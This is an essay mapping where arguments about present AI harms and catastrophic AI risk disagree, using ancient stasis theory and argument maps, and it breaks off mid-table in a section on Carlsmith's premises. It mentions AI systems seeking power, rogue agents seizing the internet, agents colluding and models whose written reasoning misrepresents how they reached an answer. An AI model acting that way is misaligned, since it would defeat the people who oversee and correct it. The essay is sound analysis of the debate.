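# Where arguments about present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk actually disagree

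## The two camps and what each one claims

Researchers, campaigners and officials who want limits on AI disagree about which of its dangers to address first. The present-harms camp holds that AI policy and research should deal first with harms already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, lost work and deception. The existential-risk camp holds that the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, deserves high or top priority. The camps had disagreed for some years before the dispute became public in spring 2023, and new exchanges were still appearing in the press in autumn 2026.

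A near-term harm is damage that AI systems do now, or will do soon without any large advance in their abilities. Examples include a hiring program that marks down women and a false face-recognition match that leads to an arrest. A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic, but not existential if civilisation rebuilt.

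The labels "near-term" and "long-term" describe the two sets of concerns poorly. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" understates how long they will last. A serious failure to control an AI system could come within a decade, so "long-term" may be wrong too. The meaning of "existential" also varies, since some in the present-harms camp apply it to threats to the existence of a particular community.

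### What the present-harms camp claims

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell are among the camp's best-known members. They wrote the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots). They make factual claims about both the harms and their causes. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attribute the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". On this view, a biased system results from decisions that people made and can be held responsible for.

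A second factual claim is that forecasts of uncontrollable AI have very little basis. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that polling experts on the probability of human-level AI yields personal judgements about something without precedent, not a frequency observed over many trials. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, denying that the term "artificial intelligence" names any coherent set of existing or near-future technologies. If that is right, the question of whether "AI" will escape control doesn't refer to anything definite.

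The camp's values centre on rights and on people who are already badly off. Müller and Spielkamp hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, and they object to calculations in which a small chance of extinction outweighs every present concern. The camp therefore calls for transparency, accountability, an end to exploitative labour practices, and assessments of how a system affects fundamental rights. These views are compatible with concern for the distant future. Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously and reject only the outsized attention given to hypothetical superhuman systems.

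### What the existential-risk camp claims

The camp concerned with catastrophic risk argues that developers cannot reliably control the AI systems they are building. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from an organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks, describes laboratories racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The camp also generally predicts that, if the technology keeps developing, somebody will eventually build autonomous agents that people cannot control at all.

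The catastrophic-risk camp's value claim rests on scale, since extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation. Some members are longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, but someone who cares only about people alive today can also give very high priority to a threat to all of them. Because extinction can't be undone, the camp favors prevention through slowing or pausing the training of the most powerful systems, tracking large pools of computing power, and building institutions early. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compares the task to preparing for a pandemic before one arrives.

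Many AI researchers hold these opinions. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is good evidence of how widespread the worry is, but Müller and Spielkamp's objection applies directly to using it as evidence of how likely the outcome is.

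### From the pause letter to late 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Its scope is broader than its reputation suggests. It discusses propaganda and the automation of jobs in the same paragraph as loss of control over civilisation, and calls for auditing, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

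Its first footnote also cites "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors objected. Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* that they agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". So the sharpest early clash was between people who agreed on some policies but disagreed about how to frame them.

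On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not rank extinction above present harms, and the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that the damage people already feel from AI must be addressed.

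Critics answered the next day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which argues that "priority" should mean urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the piece argues, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. In June, the journal Nature published an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, arguing that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build it, which suits technology firms, and lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines*, counting the journal among critics who want to push the question of existential risk aside.

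By September 2026 the company heads had gone well beyond signing a one-sentence statement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, an agency report in The Times of Israel. *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, from CBS News, reports that Amodei also warned that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet, and that this could be only six months away. His forecast is much more specific than anything in the 2023 letter or statement.

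The replies came within days. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that people in the industry have mostly made wrong predictions and that working there makes them less reliable. Gebru, interviewed by Goodman (2026) for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, saw "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt by firms to shape regulation in their own favour, and said existing law should hold them liable. In November Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, complained that talk of doom was taking all the attention away from immediate threats, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

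Alexander's October essay replied to charges of this kind. Alexander argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would make a very stupid corporate plot. The first two points are good evidence that the speakers mean what they say. But sincere warnings could still benefit the firms, and Bristow and colleagues think they do, regardless of the truth about the risk.

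### Positions that fit neither camp

Bristow and colleagues wrote their paper to attack the idea that there are two camps. In the stereotype, people in "AI ethics" see social problems with social causes and dismiss the excitement about recent systems, while people in "AI safety" or "alignment" see a technical problem, think the excitement is justified, and base their ethics on effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources. The labels are also misleading. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased policing tool isn't a safety issue for the people it flags, and longtermism is itself a position in ethics.

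Bristow and colleagues argue against the stereotype on the grounds that opinions on AI vary along many axes that need not correlate. A person may think that recent systems are a real leap in capability, that power in AI companies is dangerously concentrated and that publishing models openly is harmless, a combination that belongs to neither camp. Both the political left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. Members of both camps think that technology companies neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same regulations. Bristow and colleagues still accept that the camps are divided, and they suggest that one root of the division is the probability people assign to out-of-control AI, which in turn drives quarrels about urgency and money. They also find a separate difference in values. Because they drew heavily on press articles,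 blogs and social media posts, they can show that these positions exist but not how many people hold each.

Accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, are the most visible group outside the two camps. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, a November 2025 panel at Harvard, included them as one of three groups. Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute spoke for them, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute for the "skeptics", and Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund for the "safetyists".

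Other people hold both concerns. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) argues that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. *Are AI existential risks real*, published by Brookings, advises policymakers to give most of their time to more urgent risks while still learning to understand the existential one.

Some people reject both camps' concerns. A founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute complains in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the Trump administration and technology interests have lumped "AI safety" together with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about both unemployment and extinction. The director jokes that the ethics people mistake the safety people for accelerationists, while the accelerationists mistake them for ethicists.

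### What two studies of the research literature found

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers were the complete proceedings since 2018 of the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no such conference, so the safety papers came from an earlier dataset and from a list of 35 laboratories and various individual researchers. After a computer comparison of the papers' vocabulary, one of the two authors read each title and abstract and assigned the paper up to three categories from a list of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks.

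Some risks appeared almost entirely in one camp's papers. Ethics papers covered algorithmic management at work, data collection without consent, environmental inequity and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision. Safety papers covered outsiders who maliciously tamper with an agent's reward signal, systems that recursively improve themselves, collusion between AI agents, and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Methods that bring affected people into the research were common in ethics papers but almost absent from safety papers.

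Seven kinds of risk appeared in both sets:

- systems that nobody can interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- opaque training data
- performance that degrades when conditions change
- malicious use

Work under the shared headings serves different purposes. Ethics researchers want explanations so that someone can be held accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. The two sets of abstracts have grown more alike over the years, with safety moving towards ethics more than the reverse. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all recent abstracts sound the same.

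Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways the two communities deal with each other. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other, which can expose hidden assumptions but tends to end in personal attack. Disengagement is a refusal to discuss the differences, often with an appeal to get on with the technical work. Under compartmentalized coexistence, the two communities share conferences and committees but divide the work, one taking fairness and the other alignment, without asking how the two interact. Critical bridging means stating the disagreements openly while building joint projects, such as evaluations that both sides design. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging, but concede that confrontation may serve better where compromise would weaken regulation. They do not measure how common each mode is.

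Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in AI safety and ethics research. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them, first by keyword and then with a language model, down to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. The remaining 9.5% counted as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

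That headline number needs careful reading, because the same scoring classed 51% of those authors as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report in-group rates of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, and the three percentages fit together exactly if they either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to the nearer side. Their claim that a few people hold the communities together is also weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled at random, so most of the concentration comes from the structure of the co-author network, not the divide between the two camps. A more reliable result is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five co-author links, against 21.5% expected by chance, which shows a real but moderate separation.

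Neither study sampled the two camps directly. Much of the safety literature concerns overfitting, noisy data and faulty benchmarks, and researchers can write about any of these without taking a view on extinction. They can also work on separate topics without disagreeing, as cardiologists and oncologists do when they publish in different journals with different co-authors. A disagreement requires a proposition that one side asserts and the other denies, and counting keywords or co-authors cannot identify one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately set aside the competing philosophies behind the divide, and they list a taxonomy of the disagreements among their open problems.

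## Stasis theory: finding the question a dispute turns on

Stasis theory is an ancient method for finding the proposition that one side of a dispute asserts and the other denies. Greek and Roman teachers of public speaking developed it mainly for the law courts, where speakers used it to work out which arguments were relevant. For example, an alibi is irrelevant if both sides agree that the defendant committed the act and disagree only about whether it was right.

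Edlund's *Stasis Theory* uses the American abortion debate to show what happens when two sides have no shared question. One side says abortion is murder, and the other says women have a right to choose what happens to their bodies. These claims don't contradict each other, so each side can keep arguing for its own indefinitely. The 2023 dispute over AI was much the same. The Center for AI Safety called for making the risk of extinction a global priority, Mitchell called ignoring active harms a privilege, and a person could accept both claims.

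### From Hermagoras to Hermogenes

Hermagoras of Temnos, a Greek rhetorician of the second century BC, set out the first formal system of stasis theory. No copy of his work survives, and scholars have pieced it together from sixty quotations in later writers (Nadeau, 1959, *Classical Systems of Stases in Greek*). The Greek word *stasis* means a standing still. The Roman teacher Quintilian connects the term with the first collision between the two parties, but insists that the stasis is the kind of question the collision produces, not the collision itself (*Institutio Oratoria*, translated 1920). For example, if one party says "You did it" and the other says "I did not," the question is "Did he do it?"

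Hermagoras put four questions to any case, and the two sides can come to a halt at any of them:

- Conjecture: did it happen, or will it? Did the accused kill the man?
- Definition: what is it? Was the killing murder or manslaughter?
- Quality: how bad is it, or how far can anyone justify it? Did the accused have good reason to kill?
- Procedure: who may decide, and how? Is this the right court?

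The young Cicero adopted the same four, calling them questions about a fact, a name, a class and an action. He later used three, as Quintilian did, and neither kept procedure as a main heading. Hermogenes of Tarsus restored procedure around AD 170, in a treatise that schools used into the Renaissance, and put the four questions in a strict order. A speaker first establishes whether a thing exists, then what to call it, then how good or bad it is, and only then asks whether formal action is available. The four-part version suits the AI dispute better because so much of that dispute is about who should make decisions.

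### Heath's reconstruction and the case of Orestes

Naming the stasis gives only the general type of a dispute. To find the exact point at issue, the ancients imagined an exchange between prosecutor and defendant before writing the speech. Heath (1994), in *The substructure of stasis-theory from Hermagoras to Hermogenes*, reconstructs several versions of this exercise and argues that Hermagoras probably used the fullest one. The standard example is Orestes, who in Greek myth killed his mother, Clytaemnestra, because she had killed his father.

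1. The charge is that Orestes killed his mother.
2. The denial is that he killed her justly. Orestes admits the act and denies the wrong.
3. The resulting question is whether he killed her justly. The stasis is therefore quality.
4. The ground of the denial is that she had killed his father.
5. The rebuttal is that her own son should not have killed her, since others could have punished her without a second crime.
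6. The point for decision is whether it was right for Orestes to kill his mother because she had killed his father.

Hermagoras added a last step, in which the defence gives its strongest argument on that point. In the case of Clytaemnestra's killing, the defence argues that her character was such that the duty to punish her fell on her children above anyone else. Cicero never used this step in his sample cases.

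The question becomes more useful between the third step and the sixth because it narrows. In answer to "Was it just?", each side can say anything it likes about justice. The question at the sixth step is about the one consideration the verdict depends on, so both sides can see which arguments bear on it.

The point for decision can also belong to a different stasis from the question that led to it. In Nadeau's example, a man admits a killing but claims he was within his rights, because an old rule of the road made it lawful to kill someone lying in ambush. The prosecution replies that the victim was not lying in ambush, so the dispute about rights now depends on a question of fact.

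Ancient writers treated questions of fact more briefly. If the defendant says "I did not do it", their analysis ends with the question "Did he do it?", and both sides then collect evidence.

### Why a dispute about the future needs the question of cause

Modern teachers of rhetoric usually work with a longer list. Charney, in *Stasis*, a 2022 handbook chapter, names five stases (existence, definition, cause, value and action) and illustrates them with a stolen bicycle. The owner must show that there was a bicycle and that the neighbour now has it (existence), and that the neighbour stole it rather than borrowed it (definition). The owner must then show that the neighbour wanted the bicycle and could get into the garage (cause), that the loss matters because the bicycle was an heirloom (value), and that the court should order its return (action). Charney also counts an appeal by the neighbour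 that the wrong court heard the case as a dispute about action.

| Classical stasis | Charney's stasis | The question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Existence | Is AI harming people now? Will it kill everyone? |
| Definition | Definition | What counts as AI, as harm or as catastrophe? |
| None | Cause | What would bring the harm about, and what would prevent it? |
| Quality | Value | How bad is it beside other harms? |
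| Procedure | Action | What should governments and firms do first, and who may decide? |

The ancients had no separate stasis of cause. According to Charney, the rhetoricians Jeanne Fahnestock and Marie Secor were the first to add one, in the 1980s, because causal argument had become so common, above all in science. Disputes about the future are hard to analyze without it. A court asking whether a killing took place can examine a body and hear witnesses. Human extinction has no witnesses and no past frequency, so the only way to support a claim that it will or won't happen is to explain what would cause or prevent it. Anyone analyzing a forecast therefore has to go further than the ancients did with disputes of fact and ask each side for its grounds, as with Orestes. Those grounds will mostly be causal.

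Cause also matters because people who give the same probability may have different mechanisms in mind. A person who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI will want different laws from a person who expects an AI system to escape its developers. As Charney notes, a policy argument covers a remedy as well as a problem. The question of cause therefore comes up again when people ask whether slowing AI development would reduce the danger.

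Charney's heading of action is broader than the classical heading of procedure. Two people may agree that AI firms should slow down but disagree about whether the firms or a government should set the pace, so the questions of what should happen and who decides are worth separating.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes his claim that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed in public and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports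 that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had spoken days earlier of a frightening phase that might be hard to control. That weekend Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

People discussed at least three different claims as if they were one warning. Hubinger's 10% estimate is a forecast, so it belongs to existence. Coxon's word "gambling" is an accusation about how badly the companies are behaving, so it belongs to value. Amodei, who runs one of the accused companies, proposes what to do, which belongs to action. His proposal does not depend on Hubinger's estimate, because the essay's list of risks also includes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption, any of which might justify slowing down even if extinction were very unlikely.

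### The replies, sorted by stasis

The computer scientist Cal Newport made the plainest denial, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build superintelligent AI: "We have no idea how to create such machines." His denial addresses the question of existence, but his reason for it concerns cause. The denial follows only if one also assumes that developers cannot produce by training what they do not know how to design.

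In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) also denies the forecast, arguing that any AI strong enough to threaten the species would be "intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence". The obvious rebuttal is that a system can be extremely good at reaching its goals whatever those goals are. The analysis therefore has to continue past "Will it happen?" to a much narrower question of cause, which is whether great intelligence brings concern for human beings with it.

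Franzen's argument has gaps at this level. It covers only deliberate extermination, not a disaster an AI system causes by accident. Franzen adds that people could fight back with equally powerful AI systems that remain on their side, but that assumes developers can make powerful systems reliably loyal, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute. Franzen then turns to a different cause, arguing that people who misuse AI to oppress and kill others are the greater danger. There is little disagreement about what to do, since Franzen sees great value in political agreements on AI safety.

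David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He could mean that the danger is small (existence) or that people are overreacting to a real one (value). His other remarks concern procedure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability to a system of government approvals. Product liability makes a firm pay for damage after its product has caused it, which can deter the firm from selling a faulty chatbot. But nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so Sacks's answer on procedure is persuasive only to someone who already thinks the forecast is wrong.

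Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, who builds software for modelling groups of interacting agents, asks of the warnings, "What are we even talking about here?" The essay starts from a formula used in risk analysis:

R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H the probability of a hazard, E the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V how vulnerable that thing is. Benthall's objections concern definition, because they are that the warnings leave H, E and V vague. Benthall considers "AI" too loose a name for a hazard. The phrase in the essay's title, which comes from the AI researcher Samuel Marks, leaves the exposure unclear, because it is not obvious which outcomes are as bad as extinction. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that AI would dominate people out of an instinct for survival, Benthall observed that the exposure had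 changed from human life to human freedom from domination.

Benthall's other argument is about cause. If AI helps somebody engineer a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and if AI sets off nuclear weapons, it is the weapons. If such a virus is possible, somebody might eventually make it without AI. Benthall concludes that people who fear it should urgently build up public health institutions and rules that discourage anyone from making one. This is a good reason to do those things but a weaker reason to worry less about AI, because in Benthall's own formula anything that raises the probability of the hazard raises the risk, and anything that makes the virus arrive sooner leaves less time to prepare. Benthall, who supports regulating AI, might agree.

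Ethan Mollick's reply concerns action. Mollick's earlier complaint that talk of doom was taking all the attention followed a concession, in the interview with Mills, that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". Mollick disagrees about what to discuss and do first, and gives the example of policy that encourages employers to use AI to extend what workers can do instead of replacing them. The complaint also includes the causal claim that worry about extinction crowds out other worries, which needs its own evidence.

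The remaining replies are about who gets to decide. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the writer Philip Ball says the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". Ball mainly complains that society has let the AI industry set the terms of debate and treats the people who build the technology as the people who know best. This is a dispute about procedure, because it concerns whose testimony should count. The objection is also partly about definition, because Ball rejects a picture of AI that draws on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines.

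*If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, opens by setting the forecast aside ("Whether or not it will bring about our extinction") and asks the procedural question of why society gives "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future. The headline is about action and is based on the companies' own premise. If they believe their product could wipe out humanity, they should not be making it.

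Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked the procedural question most directly: "Should the AI industry be permitted to police and regulate itself?" Karpf and Amodei agree at the stasis of cause, since both think commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But Karpf objects that Amodei's company is a poor choice to set the pace because it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Curi and colleagues report that other critics share Gebru's suspicion of regulatory capture and say the companies are exaggerating to raise their valuations. Critics can question the companies' motives without denying the forecast, and whether this is a good objection depends on how much the case for the forecast relies on the companies' word.

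Better evidence about what AI systems can do might change Newport's mind or Franzen's. It would not resolve the objection from Karpf, who could accept every forecast in the warnings and still want someone else in charge. Amodei came closer to addressing that objection in a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation. Amodei also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on the choices of builders and of the societies that govern them. The "Stochastic Parrots" group had made a very similar point in 2023, when they traced harm to the acts of people and corporations. Amodei and the group have similar views of the cause at this general level, but they disagree about which people have been choosing badly and who should choose instead.

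### The same analysis with the roles reversed

The warnings make the existential-risk camp the prosecutor, but the present-harms camp also brings a charge, that AI is hurting people now and policy should start there. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a version of this charge when Anthropic amended one of its core safety principles. She said the company had focused on possible future catastrophes since its first safety policy and had given too little attention to harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

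Hardly anyone in the existential-risk camp would reply at the stasis of existence, by denying that AI is doing harm. The Center for AI Safety accepted in 2023 that present damage needs attention, and cases are easy to find. According to the article that quotes Khlaaf, criminals have used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in fraud schemes, attempts to write malicious software and the theft of Mexican government data. The open question at this stasis is the size of particular harms, such as how many jobs AI has eliminated.

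The same cases allow a reply at the stasis of definition. The theft of government data is a present harm and also a small instance of the misuse for cyberattacks that Amodei warns about. Someone in the existential-risk camp could say that much of the work on catastrophic misuse already deals with present harm, so the charge draws the boundary between the two in the wrong place. This reply does not address the harm to a job applicant whom a biased program has rejected.

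On the question of cause, there are two opposing replies. One is that present harms may grow into the catastrophe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how disinformation, concentrated wealth and power, and similar harms could worsen one another until together they caused or amounted to a catastrophe. If that is the most likely route, the charge is close to correct, and policy should start with present harms for the sake of the future as well. The other reply is that the catastrophe would come from a separate mechanism, such as loss of control over a very capable system, which fairer hiring software would do nothing to prevent. A person can think both routes possible, but what policy should do first depends heavily on how much weight each gets.

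The reply at value follows the pattern of Orestes. Critics charge that the existential-risk camp puts a hypothetical disaster ahead of people whom AI is injuring today. The camp admits the ordering and defends it by the scale and permanence of extinction. Müller and Spielkamp would answer that a small chance of extinction cannot cancel a violation of someone's basic rights. The question then becomes one of quality, namely whether a government may leave some present injuries without remedy in order to reduce the chance of extinction. Another critic would answer that the chance is too speculative to count, which returns the dispute to conjecture, as in the case of the ambush. Evidence about AI systems matters a great deal to this second rebuttal but hardly at all to the one about rights.

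On that question of quality, the catastrophic-risk camp's strongest argument is probably irreversibility. A society that neglects algorithmic discrimination for five years can still correct it afterward, but it can't recover from extinction. The critic can answer that the harm done in those five years is also irreversible for the people who lived through it.

On the question of action, "start there" could mean addressing present harms first, giving them a larger share of the money, or giving them priority for legislators' attention. The catastrophic-risk camp could accept one of these and reject the others. It could also say that institutions for controlling powerful systems take years to build, so work on both problems has to begin at the same time. A procedural argument could be that courts and regulators already have authority over fraud and discrimination, so new laws should address dangers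 that no authority yet covers. The present-harms camp would answer that this legal authority has not led to much enforcement.

Opponents of the existential-risk camp can stop its argument at the first question by denying the forecast, whereas opponents of the present-harms camp usually have to concede that the harm exists, so that dispute starts at a later question, about cause, value or action. This gives the present-harms camp an advantage in argument, but it does not settle how large the existential risk is.

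### What the method cannot do

Ancient rhetoricians disagreed about how to classify some of their textbook cases. In one, the law lets a husband kill an adulterer caught in the act. A husband finds a eunuch in his wife's bed, kills him, and is charged with homicide. Hermogenes called this a case of definition, because the facts are clear and the question is whether the eunuch's act counts as adultery. Other rhetoricians called it a case of quality, because the husband admits the killing and claims that the law permitted it. Heath traces the difference to how far each analyst follows the exchange. The case is one of quality if the analysis stops at the husband's first plea, but becomes one of definition once the prosecution replies that a eunuch cannot commit adultery.

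The autumn replies can also be classified in more than one way. Franzen's falls under existence if the analyst considers only its denial, and under cause if the analyst also considers the grounds for that denial. A reader who took the title of Ball's essay as its thesis would put it under existence rather than procedure. Charney treats these classifications as interpretations that others may challenge, and knows of no study that has sorted a text into stases by its wording alone.

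Heath concludes that the whole scheme broke down in antiquity for a related reason. In theory the first exchange of charge and denial fixed the stasis, but in practice the later steps kept changing it. Quintilian merged the two rounds into one question, and Hermogenes dropped the step-by-step model but kept the list of stases. The model still works as a set of prompts for finding what a dispute depends on, though two careful people may still find different things.

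Speakers also change stasis in the middle of an argument, as Sacks does when he moves from panic to liability law. This is not always evasion. Charney points out that a claim at one stasis often supports a claim at another, which is why she prefers to classify whole paragraphs rather than single sentences. A useful test is whether the speaker would give up the conclusion if the supporting claim failed. If Sacks would oppose government approvals even after accepting Hubinger's estimate, his opposition does not depend much on his remark about panic.

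Some questions may not yet be decidable. Hermagoras kept a separate list of questions that have no stasis, including those with too little evidence to make a case and those with evidence too evenly balanced to decide. Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about expert polls resembles an objection of the first kind, since it would show that the forecast is unsupported, not that it is false. Newport and Franzen give reasons to think the forecast is false or unlikely, and the existential-risk camp needs a different answer to each position.

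Finally, a speaker may grant a point only for the sake of argument. Charney repeats a story that Abraham Lincoln, as a trial lawyer, would cheerfully concede point after point until the opposing lawyer discovered that Lincoln had given away six points he could not have kept in order to win the seventh. Current Affairs makes this kind of concession with "whether or not," and Karpf makes one with "even if we grant." Karpf's concession concerns only whether Amodei means his warning, not whether the warning is correct. In a tally of views on extinction risk, it would be wrong to count either reply as for or against the forecast.

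## Argument maps: finding the premise where two chains of reasoning part

An argument map is a diagram or list showing which premises support or attack which conclusions. Unlike stasis theory, which narrows a dispute by following one charge and the reply to it, a map sets out everything each side relies on, making it easier to find the premise that one side accepts and the other rejects. The best-known maps of the AI dispute concern extinction, and several give each premise a probability so that readers can calculate how much a disagreement about it matters.

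### Splitting an argument and supplying what it leaves out

Whoever draws the map starts with the conclusion and works backwards through the reasons for it, writing each one as a separate sentence that could be true or false on its own. A simplified version of the present-harms camp's argument has three premises:

1. AI systems are already harming people, for example by discriminating against job applicants.
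2. Governments could prevent much of this harm by enforcing and extending the law.
3. Forecasts that AI will escape human control have very little basis.

The conclusion is that AI policy should deal first with the harms already occurring. On a diagram, the three premises share one arrow to the conclusion because they support it only together. For example, if governments could do nothing about discrimination, the fact that it occurs would be no reason to start there. Another argument is that enforcing today's laws builds institutions that a later emergency would need. It gets its own arrow because it supports the conclusion even if premise 3 is false. A critic can defeat a joint argument by refuting one premise, but has to answer each independent argument separately.

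A critic can attack a premise, the conclusion, or the step between them. Someone in the existential-risk camp might deny premise 3 by pointing to AI agents that have already misbehaved. They might also argue for the opposite conclusion without disputing the premises, on the grounds that extinction is irreversible. Or they might accept all three premises and say that the conclusion doesn't follow.

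That last objection is correct about the argument as stated. The argument's premises are about what is happening and what could happen, but its conclusion is about what policy should do, so it must rely on an unstated premise about values. To supply that premise, the mapper assumes that the speaker means the argument to hold together, and looks for the weakest premise that would complete it. "Policy should deal with a known, preventable harm before one whose probability nobody can estimate" is enough. "Hypothetical harms don't matter" would also complete it, but that is a much stronger claim, and Müller and Spielkamp, who say they take long-term risks seriously, would reject it. Adding it would misrepresent them and make their argument too easy to attack.

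Gaps like this are common. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to map what guests on a long-running podcast said about AI, and found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of the conclusions. The guests stated 95.1% of their forecasts but left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated. So a map that includes only what people state will understate how much they rely on values.

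### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The worry is that such systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal.

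Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chance that all six hold by 2070 is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubting the premises. Collections of narrow programs might do most of the work that seems to need a planning agent (premise 2). Training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it (premise 3). Early accidents might prompt a response before anything worse happens (premise 4), and a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the end of human control (premise 5). A sceptic might find all these reasons more convincing than Carlsmith does. The sceptic's figures below are invented for illustration. The last two columns show each person's total if that person adopts the other's figure for one premise only.

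| Premise | Carlsmith | Sceptic | Carlsmith's new total | Sceptic's new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems will be possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 5.1% | 0.37% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 60% | 3.9% | 0.49% |
| 3. Safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 10% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 4. Some will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 4.0% | 0.48% |
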